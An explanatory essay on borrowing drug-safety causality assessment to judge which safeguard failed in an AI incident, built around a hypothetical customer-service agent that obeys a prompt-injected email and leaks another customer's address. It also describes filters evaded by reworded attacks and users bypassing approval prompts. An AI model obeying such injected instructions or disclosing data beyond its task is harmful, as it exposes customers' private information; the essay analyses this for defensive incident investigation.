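# Attributing AI incidents to failed safeguards with causality assessment from drug safety

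## The question, and why drug safety is a place to look for an answer

Causality assessment means judging how likely it is that a suspected cause produced the harm in a particular case. Drug-safety specialists have used fixed questions and criteria since the 1970s to decide whether a medicine caused a patient's reaction. People who investigate AI incidents face a similar problem. When an AI system harms someone despite safeguards that should have prevented it, investigators want to know which safeguard failed and whether it is good enough to keep. Applying drug-safety methods to this problem is a proposal rather than an established practice, and parts of the methods may not work for AI.

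An invented case shows the difficulty. An online retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts, issues refunds and sends replies on its own. It receives an email that looks like a complaint about a late parcel, but the sender has added a paragraph telling the agent to look up a different customer and include that customer's home address and order history in the reply. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent follows the instruction and sends the customer's private data to a stranger.

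The retailer had three protections. The model's developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests (refusal training). An input filter, a separate program, scanned each incoming email for malicious instructions before the agent read it. A staff member had to approve any large transfer of money. The log shows that the filter passed the email and that the agent did not refuse. It contains no approval request because no money moved.

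Which protection failed? The filter is the obvious candidate, but the agent could also have stopped the leak by refusing the request. The approval step worked as designed but did not prevent the leak. An engineer at the retailer might add that the agent should never have had access to every customer's record, in which case the failure was a missing protection. All of these explanations can be true at once, and the log does not show how to divide the blame among them.

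### What counts as an incident

An *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. A *near miss* is the same kind of event without the harm. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include the retailer's three protections, a monitor that watches what an agent does, and network isolation that keeps the agent away from outside computers.

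Not everyone uses the word "incident" this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ most in how they treat harm that nearly happened.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if an AI system leads to actual harm, directly or indirectly. Its definition, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is a "hazard". The OECD also monitors news stories about AI, using language models to sort them by these two definitions (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*).

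The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. This definition is broader in that a published allegation is enough, and the editors do not try to establish every fact themselves. It is narrower in that a near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the outcome. For example, the event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

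The EU's AI Act has no general term and defines only a "serious incident". The list that Sidhu and colleagues quote covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not include near misses.

The leaked address would probably qualify under all three, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, if somebody reported the leak publicly. If the agent had sent the data but the reply had bounced because the stranger's mailbox was full, the OECD would count a hazard, the database would count a near harm, and the AI Act would count nothing. If the filter had caught the email, the OECD might still call that a hazard, but the database would usually leave it out. The collections therefore hold many more of a safeguard's failures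 than its successes, which makes it hard to tell from them how often the safeguard fails.

Editors and regulators already ask about cause. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to decide whether an event belongs in the database by asking whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This *but-for test* treats the system as a whole, and they warn that an "implicated" system need not be the sole or even the dominant cause. Reporting forms go a little further. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission asks on its form what the likely cause was, and the OECD asks on its form whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions with too little guidance will produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. In the retailer's case, "the likely cause" could be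 the filter, the model, the missing access limit or the person who wrote the email.

### The same problem with medicines

A patient starts an antibiotic and breaks out in a rash four days later. The cause may be the antibiotic, the infection, another medicine or a new brand of soap.

Drug-safety specialists therefore distinguish adverse events from adverse drug reactions. An *adverse event* is any harmful medical occurrence during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. An *adverse drug reaction* is an adverse event that the drug caused, or that someone suspects it of causing. The rash is an adverse event, and it is also an adverse drug reaction if a causal link to the antibiotic is "at least a reasonable possibility", in the words of the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025).

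That guideline, which took effect in March 2026, belongs to a set of rules that drug regulators share internationally. Under it, if a doctor or patient reports an event spontaneously, regulators count it as a reaction even when the reporter says nothing about the cause. This rule helps regulators miss as few warnings as possible, but it also means that the "reactions" on file are only suspected ones, and somebody still has to judge whether the drug caused them.

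Judging whether a drug caused a particular adverse reaction is hard. Naidu (2013), in *Causality assessment*, a review of practice in the pharmaceutical industry, gives the main reasons. Adverse reactions are rarely specific to one drug. A rash, for example, looks much the same whatever caused it. There is usually no diagnostic test that could identify the cause. The most informative experiment would be *rechallenge*, giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns, but doctors can rarely justify that ethically. They can more easily try *dechallenge*, stopping the drug to see whether the reaction goes away, but many rashes fade on their own. Most cases are rated somewhere between "certain" and "unlikely".

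For a long time, the only method was expert judgement. A specialist or a panel read the file and gave a verdict based on experience. Specialists disagreed, and because their verdicts were unstructured, nobody could tell where their reasoning differed. According to Naidu, the field turned to structured tools to try to reduce that disagreement.

American and European regulators also had a more practical complaint, that they received too many reports with no evidence of a link between the drug and the event. Investigators and companies running drug trials read "reasonable possibility" so cautiously that they reported events which were common, probably unrelated to the drug, or likely to be signs of the patient's own disease. The regulators pressed companies to adopt a validated procedure. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* describes a system for assessing single cases, which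 the centre developed with the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme, and calls it a practical tool.

The result was the *causality scale*, a fixed set of questions or criteria that turns a judgement into a category such as "possible" or "probable". Naidu broadly favours structure but concedes that nobody has shown that any of these systems gives a precise and reliable estimate of how likely the causal link is. Naidu says a good method should lead different assessors with the same information to the same conclusion, let them explain how they reached it, and have them weigh the suspected drug against other possible causes. All three features would also help an investigator examining the retailer's log.

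*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to work out how AI incident reporting should be set up. Drug safety is useful here because its assessors have to reach a graded judgement on a single case from a thin report, with several possible causes and no decisive test. Many AI incidents will look like that, at least to anyone outside the company that ran the system.

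### How the idea crossed over

The American physician and informatics researcher Peter Embí proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* for monitoring algorithms used in health care, by analogy with *pharmacovigilance*, the specialist term for monitoring medicines. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement*, Embí traces the idea to a research meeting in Portland, Oregon. When the question came up of how to deal with the unintended consequences of machine-learning algorithms, he answered that "something akin to pharmacovigilance" was going to be important.

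Embí made the case in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. In an announcement from the Regenstrief Institute, Embí argued that an algorithm's performance changes when hospitals deploy it with different data, settings and users, and that those changes can make a beneficial tool harmful. Drug regulators face a similar problem, because even a trial with thousands of patients will miss some adverse effects, so monitoring has to continue after approval. The definition in Embí (2024), which cites the commentary as its source, covers evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Of these tasks, understanding the effects is the one that requires a judgement about cause.

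Three years after the commentary, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) made the fullest attempt to apply drug-safety methods to AI. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, they identified five practices that people who monitor AI could borrow.

Drug trials seldom include more than 3,000 people, so regulators keep studying a medicine in the wider population after approving it. Balendran and colleagues want AI systems to be evaluated after approval too, using data from other hospitals, later years and different clinical settings. They also propose case reports for any "adverse AI-system reaction". Anyone in contact with the system could file one, recording the software version, the sequence of events and the working environment as well as the error. Shared vocabularies would let hospitals compare reports. A document like the leaflet in a medicine box would list the adverse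 events that doctors and patients should expect and how often they occur.

The remaining practice is causality assessment, and Balendran and colleagues make a good argument for it. Finding out whether a drug caused an event can save a useful drug from withdrawal, and it can identify another drug that explains the event better. They worry that a hospital might similarly waste a useful AI system by switching it off without trying to correct it. The retailer could make the same mistake by replacing its filter when something else caused the problem.

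Their translation from medicines to AI is short, however. For medicines they describe dechallenge, rechallenge and a set of six categories that runs from "certain" to "unassessable". For AI they suggest reproducing the error, removing components to see which one mattered, and possibly retraining or redesigning the system. They give no AI counterpart to the six categories, so an investigator could run these experiments but would have no scale for recording a verdict such as "possible" or "probable". They also don't single out safeguards, which are meant to stop bad outputs. The possible causes they name all help to produce or interpret an output: acquisition devices, preprocessing software, interpretability tools, biases in the training data and human interpretation.

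The omission is understandable, because Balendran and colleagues were writing mainly about hospitals, where a scanner or a mislabelled dataset is a likely cause. They do say that their ideas apply outside health care. They also acknowledge that the analogy with drugs has limits, since an AI system's behaviour in a new place depends on many more factors than a drug's does, and developers can update it far more easily. Easy updating probably helps an investigator run experiments, but it also means the filter that passed the email may no longer exist by the time anyone examines it.

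More recent use of the term has stayed close to monitoring. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* treats algorithmovigilance as an established word and lists what to monitor: drifting performance, safety events, results for subgroups of patients, user behaviour, effects on workflow, complaints, and unintended access or exclusion. The list does not include a method for tracing one bad event back to one part of the system.

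### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When people say that a safeguard "was to blame", they may be making any of three claims.

They may mean that it failed. A *safeguard failure* is a case in which a safeguard does not prevent a harm it was meant to prevent. By that definition, the input filter failed because it was meant to catch instructions like the one in the email. The approval step did not fail, because it was not meant to protect addresses.

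They may mean that the failure caused the harm, which needs a separate argument. Suppose the attacker had a dozen differently worded emails ready, and the filter would have let the next one through. The filter failed on the first email, but catching that email would have delayed the leak by only a few minutes.

Or they may mean that the safeguard is *inadequate*, that it fails more often than its purpose allows. That is a claim about many cases, and one leak is very little evidence about it. A filter that stops all but one malicious email in a million will look the same as a useless one to the customer whose address leaked. A useless filter can also go months without anyone being harmed, because the model behind it keeps refusing.

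Drug safety has a counterpart for two of these. Causality scales assess whether the suspected medicine caused the harm in a single case. Finding out whether the medicine itself has a problem requires looking at many cases together. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre typically needs more than one report before it can identify a safety signal, its term for a suspicion about a medicine strong enough to communicate.

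The question of whether the safeguard failed is harder to match in drug safety. When a patient gets a rash after taking an antibiotic, investigators ask whether the drug caused the rash, not whether the drug failed. The closest equivalent in the European Medicines Agency guideline is "lack of efficacy", meaning that a medicine did not work. The guideline lists this under "other observations", alongside overdose and medication error, with a note that it may or may not come with an adverse event. A filter that lets a malicious email through is much more like a medicine that did not work than one that caused a rash, but drug-safety specialists built their scales for cases like the rash.

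## What it means for a safeguard to fail

The customer whose address leaked cannot tell whether the filter misjudged the malicious email or somebody had switched the filter off the day before. The retailer's engineers need to know, because they would retrain the filter in the first case and change who may switch it off in the second.

### Seven kinds of failure

The table gives seven versions of the email case. In all of them the stranger receives the customer's data.

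| Kind | What happened | Repair | Does it count against the filter's design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The retailer never installed an input filter | Install one | No |
| Switched off | An engineer disabled the filter during an update and forgot to turn it back on | Restrict who can disable it, and sound an alarm while it is off | Usually not |
| Out of reach | The filter scans the text of emails, but the instruction sat in an attached PDF | Send attachments through the filter | No, only against where the retailer placed it |
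| Missed | The filter scanned the email and rated it harmless | Retrain or replace the filter | Only if it misses too often |
| Ignored | The filter flagged the email, and an employee released it without reading it | Send fewer alerts, or hold flagged emails until someone has read them | Sometimes |
| Evaded | The attacker knew how the filter worked and reworded the email until it passed | Hire people to attack the filter, and add a protection that does not depend on wording | Usually |
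| Too narrow | The specification covered requests for passwords and payments, and the email asked for an address | Rewrite the specification | Yes, against the specification |

An absent filter is not strictly a safeguard failure, but investigators still need somewhere to record it. Telling other categories apart depends on details that a log may not hold. For example, a filter was out of reach if it never examined the text that carried the instruction, and too narrow if it examined the text but correctly applied a rule that left out addresses. A filter that was too narrow still failed, because a safeguard's purpose decides whether it failed. Its developers could fairly say that it worked, but the retailer bought it to stop leaks, and it did not stop this one.

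The list sorts failures by their repairs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) contains a similar rule, under which two incidents share a failure mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. Scanning attachments would not fix a filter that is off, so those two leaks have different failure modes. The mechanism has to be specific because a broad one could reduce the list to a single entry. For example, none of the seven versions would have leaked anything if the retailer had limited the agent to the records of the customer who wrote in.

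Different people have to make these repairs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses a very similar leak through prompt injection. It lists weak input screening and malicious web pages among the factors, and points out that such factors suggest corrections for different parties to make. The filter's developer can fix a miss, but only the retailer can make sure that somebody reads the alerts.

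Industrial investigators often use a shorter list. *Barriers and Root Cause Analysis* (2025) describes a search for barriers that failed, that nobody used or that did not exist. This list is enough to find a gap, but "failed" covers everything from a missed email to a specification that was too narrow, and only some of those failures raise questions about the filter's design.

Incident statistics can also leave out absent safeguards. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and gave each one primary failure. In one incident, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues recorded the detector's unreliability as the primary failure, although they blamed the incident's severity on the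 procedure around the detector and noted that no human had to confirm the alert before the armed response. They classed the missing confirmation as a contributing failure, and their totals exclude contributing failures.

Outsiders often won't be able to tell which row of the table applies. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, had experts label the goals, technologies and technical failures in 41 public incidents and mark each label "known" or "potential". Slightly more than half of the labels were "potential".

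### When a failure counts against the design

The table's last column is debatable, especially for safeguards that people switch off or ignore. Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with those checks bypassed. It also describes a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

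Anthropic was arguing for an automatic classifier to replace the prompts, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, the decline within a session suggests that the number of prompts was part of the problem. An investigator who looked at a single session would probably blame a careless user, but the figures for all the sessions are evidence against a safeguard that requires more attention than people will give.

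Evasion usually counts against the design because anyone who builds a filter to stop attackers should expect them to study it. Testing with hired attackers helps somewhat. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

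A specification that is too narrow may need repeated repair. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by AI agents that edited a personal collection of documents. The most common was out-of-date documentation. Each automatic check blocked one form of this failure, such as a wrong file count, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. This was one person's low-stakes system, but a filter that blocks requests for passwords could likewise need extending to payments, and then to addresses.

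Accident investigators who use the Tripod Beta method call a barrier that worked as designed but could not stop the event an "inadequate barrier", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Effortlessly organize the evidence*. They treat it as a sign of a problem in the design specification. An inadequate safeguard, by contrast, is one that fails too often.

### Vaccine failure and failure to vaccinate

Vaccines are a close parallel in medicine because they also exist to prevent harm. *The concept of vaccination failure* (Heininger, Bachtiar and colleagues, 2012) defines *vaccination failure* as the occurrence of a specific disease in a person despite previous vaccination. The cause may be *vaccine failure*, where the vaccine itself did not protect the person, or *failure to vaccinate* appropriately.

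The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) P I* (2013) calls a case a confirmed clinical vaccine failure only if the person was "appropriately and fully vaccinated", had enough time to develop protection, and caught the specific disease that the vaccine prevents. If nobody has confirmed which disease it was, the failure is only suspected. An investigator could similarly check whether the retailer's filter was on, whether the email went through it, and whether the email was a type of attack it should catch.

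The *Cumulative Glossary with a focus on Pharmacovigilance* (2023), from CIOMS, an international council that publishes definitions for drug safety, lists reasons for both kinds of failure. Its reasons for failure to vaccinate include shortages, incomplete courses, storage problems, expired doses and poor recommendations. An absent or switched-off filter belongs in this category. So does a retailer's decision to scan emails but not attachments, which is a planning mistake similar to a poor recommendation.

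A vaccine counts as failing if it is not fully effective against its targets, which corresponds to a missed email, or if it does not cover every strain, which corresponds to a specification that is too narrow. Vaccinologists therefore treat a narrow specification as a vaccine failure, even if the factory followed it exactly.

An ignored alert is harder to classify. A vaccine prepares the immune system, which then has to respond. If a patient's immune system is too weak to respond, CIOMS still lists the case under vaccine failure. *Influenza vaccine failure* (2018) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the vaccinated person was capable of a protective response. The retailer would have to choose between the same two approaches if a filter sent accurate alerts to a review team with no time to read them.

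Both kinds of failure can contribute to the same outbreak. *Interplay of missed opportunity for vaccination and poor response to the vaccine* describes a measles outbreak in a Mumbai slum where many children had not received all their doses. Among children under five, two doses were only 64% effective. Reaching every child would have helped but would not have made the vaccine work better. Similarly, a retailer whose filter was off for half the week and weak for the other half would need to keep the filter on and strengthen it.

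The comparison with vaccines fails for evasion because an attacker can search deliberately for a way past a filter, while viruses mutate at random. Some mutations do happen to get past people's immunity. CIOMS lists "escape mutants", variants that a vaccine no longer stops, and *Factors associated with influenza vaccination failure and severe disease* gives a changed strain as the most likely explanation for vaccination failure in the northern hemisphere in the 2014–2015 season. But an attacker can obtain a copy of the filter, try hundreds of wordings in private and send the retailer only the one that passes. The same wording may work again the next day, and the attacker can share it. A filter that caught nearly everything last month may therefore catch nothing from someone who has found the right wording.

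The parallel is also weaker when judging whether a safeguard was used "appropriately". Licences and official recommendations specify how doctors should give a vaccine, so an investigator can check whether they did. A retailer that installs an input filter may have no comparable document, which makes it hard to tell whether a leak came from a fault in the filter or from the way the retailer used it.

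### One miss from a filter that catches 97%

Even if investigators establish that the filter scanned the email and missed the instruction, they do not yet know whether the filter is good enough. Suppose it is specified to catch 97% of malicious emails, and attackers send 10,000. It should miss about 300. If every email has the same independent chance of getting through, the number missed will usually fall between about 265 and 335. The email that leaked the customer's address could be one of these expected misses, so the leak is consistent with the filter meeting its specification.

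A miss is likely long before the ten-thousandth email. The probability of at least one miss in *n* attacks is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 26% for 10 attacks, 50% for 23 and 95% for 100.

Each of the 300 misses is a safeguard failure. Whether the filter is inadequate depends on its purpose. If every missed email leaks somebody's home address, 300 leaks are probably far too many, and the filter is inadequate even though it meets its specification. But suppose the agent's refusal training stops 99 of every 100 malicious emails that get past the filter. Then about 3 leaks remain, and the retailer might reasonably accept the same filter. It might even accept one that catches only 95% of malicious emails and so breaches its specification, since about 5 leaks would remain. Estimating the true rate from incidents is harder.

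A percentage also means little unless the developer states which attacks it covers. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers and, after the improvements, 7% of Apollo's attacks. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the rate in ordinary use. In another test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models that ran with the classifier and related checks. This is weak evidence for the safeguards, because only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without them.

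### Safeguards that must never fail

A single miss shows that a safeguard has failed if its specification allows no misses. Suppose the retailer had set up its database to refuse the agent every record except that of the customer who wrote in. The rule is fixed and involves no judgement about wording, so one leaked record proves that the rule is wrong or that somebody installed it wrongly.

A very low promised rate works nearly the same way. If a developer promises one miss in a million attacks and the safeguard fails within the first 100, then either the promise was false or an event with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 occurred.

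It is not always clear whether one failure is enough to show that a safeguard does not work. Anthropic lists sending code or secrets to an outside destination among its "hard denies", the actions its classifier is designed never to approve. The classifier still has to recognise such an action. If it recognised the action and approved it anyway, one case would show that the rule does not work. If it mistook the action for a routine upload, the case would be an ordinary miss, and investigators would need to know how often such misses happen.

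English hospitals have tried to apply a standard of this sort to patient safety. NHS England's *Never Events framework 2024 consultation findings* (2025) defines a "never event" as an incident that is "wholly preventable" because strong protective barriers exist nationally and every provider should have put them in place. Even one such event is a warning sign about how an organisation carries out existing safety advice, according to *NHS Never Events* (2026) by the law firm Penningtons. Suspicion falls first on the hospital rather than on the barrier's design, much as it does with failure to vaccinate.

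The principle depends on barriers being that strong, but NHS England's *Evolving our approach to patient safety* reports that many of the designated never events lacked barriers robust enough to justify calling them "wholly preventable". Some events with strong barriers, such as connecting a patient to air instead of oxygen, did become rarer. In the retailer's case, declaring that the filter must never fail does not make it more accurate, and a later miss would show mainly that the manager expected too much of it.

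Security specialists disagree about whether a filter with a known miss rate is ever acceptable against attackers. *The Economist* argued that engineers should allow for faults in language models and build in redundancy, as Victorian bridge-builders did with unreliable iron. The software developer Simon Willison replied in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* (2025) that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and find it.

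Tolerances make sense when nobody is trying to get past the safeguard, such as when an agent sometimes confuses two customers with the same name. Against an attacker who can easily try 100 wordings, a 97% filter offers little protection, and Willison's argument is stronger. Willison recommends removing one of the three abilities that together make this kind of theft possible: reading private data, reading text from strangers and sending information out. The retailer's agent had all three. On this view, the mistake was to rely on the filter at all, and the engineers could have recognised it before the first malicious email arrived.

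## When a safeguard's failure counts as a cause of the harm

An antibiotic that causes a rash acts on the patient's body, whereas the retailer's filter just let the malicious email through. The agent then read the email as it would have if the retailer had never bought a filter. Before anyone asks how likely it is that the filter caused the leak, they need a reason to think that letting something through can be a cause at all.

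### How doing nothing can be a cause

Philosophers call this causation by omission. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, uses a houseplant to explain the difficulty. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Most people would say that Barry's failure caused its death. But Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, didn't water the plant either, and it would have lived if he had. If Barry's failure is a cause because watering would have saved the plant, then so is everyone else's, including Carlos's. The same problem arises with the retailer's leak, which could have been stopped by a second filter, an employee reading every reply, or a passer-by unplugging the server.

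One solution is to deny that omissions are ever causes, perhaps because a cause must pass energy to its effect. *Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen, 2022) recounts the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's reply that pulling the trigger of a cocked revolver only removes a catch holding back the hammer, and a spring then drives the hammer forward. If the absence of the catch cannot be a cause, it is hard to explain how pulling the trigger fires the gun. It would be equally hard to explain how switching off a filter can lead to a leak.

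The opposite solution is to count every omission as a cause. The philosopher David Lewis thought there was far more causation by omission than people would normally want to mention. On this view, Carlos's failure is a cause, but not one worth mentioning. McGrath objects that people don't merely leave Carlos out; if asked, they would sincerely deny that he caused the death. Lewis's answer would also give an investigator an endless list of causes for every leak.

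McGrath's own solution is that an omission causes a harm if the missing act would have prevented the harm and would have been a normal way to prevent it, according to some standard that applies to the situation. The standard need not be moral. An alarm clock has no duties, but it is supposed to ring at the set time, and McGrath points out that this is true even of an unreliable clock. Similarly, a filter that misses 3% of malicious emails is still supposed to catch each one, so a miss can be a cause even when everyone expected some misses.

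Standards can conflict. If Barry had been a habitual liar, his failure would have been normal for him but still abnormal by the standard of keeping promises. McGrath thinks violating one suitable standard is enough, so a filter whose specification was too narrow can be a cause even though it followed its written rules. A protection that never existed, such as a limit on which records the agent could open, can be a cause only if a law, an industry practice or the retailer's own policy called for it. An investigator who names a missing protection as a cause should therefore also name the standard that required it.

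Ordinary judgements seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Cause by Omission and Norm*, Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) analysed answers from 65 people who read about a machine that broke down after two workers, Janet, whose job was to oil it, and Kate, both failed to do so. When the story made Kate the official backup, 92% of participants agreed that her failure caused the breakdown, compared with 21% when nobody expected her to oil the machine. The groups were small, and a survey can show only how people use the word "cause". Still, whether readers of an incident report see a backup safeguard's failure as a cause will probably depend on whether somebody had given the safeguard that job.

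Vaassen argues that standards alone cannot settle which absences are causes. Once someone pulls a gun's trigger, the catch is supposed to release the hammer, so the catch's absence is normal, yet it still seems to be a cause of the shot. This is a counterexample to the simple rule that only abnormal absences are causes. Under McGrath's rule the absence still counts as a cause, because the catch would normally have prevented the shot if nobody had pulled the trigger. But some revolvers cock and release the hammer in a single pull, and their catch could prevent the shot only by malfunctioning, so Vaassen concludes that McGrath's rule fails for them.

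Investigators could face a similar case if engineers switched the filter off for scheduled maintenance, following every rule, and the malicious email arrived ten minutes later. Leaving the filter out of the explanation because nobody broke a rule would make the leak harder to understand. A standard is useful for excluding passers-by and distant strangers, but it shouldn't exclude a step that the attack depended on.

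Lawyers are still debating the question too. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines the legal theorist Andrew Simester's view that omissions can be causes. Stark wants a fuller explanation of why the law should call them causes rather than treat them as a separate ground for holding someone responsible. An incident investigator can probably leave this question open, since either approach requires knowing what would have happened if the safeguard had worked.

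### Two layers and two routes

For a safeguard's failure, the but-for test asks whether the safeguard would have prevented the harm if it had worked.

In the retailer's original case, the email had to get past two layers. The filter had to miss it and the agent had to obey it:

leak = filter missed AND agent obeyed

There would have been no leak if the filter had caught the email, or if the agent had refused. Both failures pass the but-for test, so the engineer who blames the filter and the one who blames the model can both be right.

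Now suppose the attacker puts the same instruction in the text of the email and in an attached PDF. The retailer has one scanner for text and another for attachments. Each scanner deletes any malicious instruction it finds and passes on the rest. Both miss, and the agent will obey any copy that reaches it:

leak = text scanner missed OR attachment scanner missed

The instruction was in both the text and the PDF, so the agent would still have found it if only one of the two scanners, text or attachment, had worked. Neither scanner's failure therefore passes the but-for test. An investigator who relied on that test alone would have to conclude that neither failure caused the leak, even though the leak happened because both scanners failed.

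The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation*, meaning causation in a particular case, that deals with this problem. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three conditions, which in simplified form are:

1. The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
2. Under some permitted setting of the other facts, the harm passes the but-for test for the suspected cause.
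3. The cause includes nothing unnecessary. "The scanner missed and it was a Tuesday" is not a cause if "the scanner missed" is enough.

To apply this to the text scanner, suppose the attachment scanner had caught its copy. The leak would then have depended entirely on the text scanner, so the text scanner's miss counts as a cause. The attachment scanner's miss counts as a cause for the same reason.

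The difficult part is deciding which settings to permit. Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition let an investigator imagine changes to the other facts, within limits. Other researchers found examples in which it produced strange results. Under Halpern's stricter 2015 version, an investigator may hold other facts as they actually were but may not change them.

The stricter version works well when an attacker has a second email ready. Suppose the first email gets past the filter and causes a leak, so the attacker never sends the second, which would also have got through. The miss fails the but-for test, because if the filter had caught the first email, the attacker would have sent the second and the leak would still have happened. But if the investigator holds fixed the fact that the attacker sent no second email, catching the first would have prevented the leak, so the miss was a cause.

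The stricter version gives a different answer from the original for the two scanners. Both scanners missed, and the leak would have been prevented only if both had caught it, so the cause is the pair of misses and each miss is only part of a cause. Halpern sees advantages in both versions. The original gives the natural verdict that each miss was a cause, while the stricter one distinguishes a harm that needed both failures from a harm that needed only one.

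The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues for something close to the stricter verdict in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004). In her example, two workers at a chemical plant must press separate buttons at the same moment to prevent an explosion, and neither bothers to. If one button had been jammed, the other worker's failure would seem not to have caused the explosion, just as a swimmer who stays on the beach does not cause a drowning if sharks would have made rescue impossible. Replacing the jammed button with a negligent worker should make no causal difference, so neither worker's failure was a cause in the original case. The cause was their failure to press both buttons together, and each worker shares responsibility for that.

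Sartorio's argument depends on the intuition about the jammed button, which a supporter of Halpern and Pearl's original definition could reject. The disagreement makes little difference to what needs repair. With two layers, fixing either one would have prevented the leak. With two routes, the retailer has to fix both scanners, whether they were two causes or two parts of one cause.

The verdict also depends on how much detail the investigator includes in the model. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, acknowledge that two closely related models of the same event can give opposite answers. Suppose the log shows that the agent obeyed the text of the email and never opened the PDF. If the investigator adds this to the model, the text scanner's miss is a cause and the attachment scanner's is not, even under the stricter version. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts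 that this makes judgements of causation somewhat subjective. Investigators who disagree about a leak should therefore write down their models, because they may find that they disagree about what the agent read rather than about what a cause is.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under the original definition, something either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends that definition with a *degree of responsibility*. This is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on the suspected cause. The degree is 0 for anything that was not a cause.

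Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

In the case with two layers, nothing else has to change before the leak depends on the filter, so the filter's miss has a degree of 1, as does the agent's failure to refuse. In the case with two routes, one other scanner has to change first, so each miss has a degree of 1/2. If the attacker had used three routes, each miss would have had a degree of 1/3.

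The degree measures how close the harm came to depending on one safeguard alone. It doesn't predict what a repair would achieve, since fixing one of the two scanners would have prevented nothing. Dividing the blame is a separate problem, and the degrees can't be read as shares of it because those for the two layers add up to 2.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what someone knew beforehand. Suppose an engineer switches off the filter, believing there is a 90% chance that a backup filter is running. The backup is off, and the email gets through. Switching off the filter has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the leak, but the engineer's degree of blame is only 0.1, because the engineer saw only a 10% chance that this action would cause the leak. If a glance at the control panel would have shown that the backup was off, a critic could fairly judge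 the engineer by what the engineer should have known, and the degree of blame would rise to 1.

### The probability of necessity

The calculations so far assume that the investigator knows what would have happened. This is often uncertain with a language model, because models usually generate text partly at random. The agent might obey the malicious email on one run and refuse it on the next.

The *probability of necessity* is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. If a filter was off when a leak happened, it is the probability that the filter would have prevented that leak had it been on. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much we can learn about this probability from the rates of harm.

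Suppose engineers run the retailer's agent 100 times with the filter off and 100 times with it on, and get 8 leaks and 2 leaks. Imagine the same 100 situations unfolding both ways. At most 2 of the 8 leaks would have happened anyway, so the filter would have prevented at least 6 of the 8, or 0.75. It might have prevented all 8, if the 2 leaks with the filter on came from other situations. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore between 0.75 and 1. Tian and Pearl's general formula, with "off" and "on" describing the filter, is:

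max[0, P(leak | off) − P(leak | on)] / P(leak | off) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(leak | off), P(no leak | on)] / P(leak | off)

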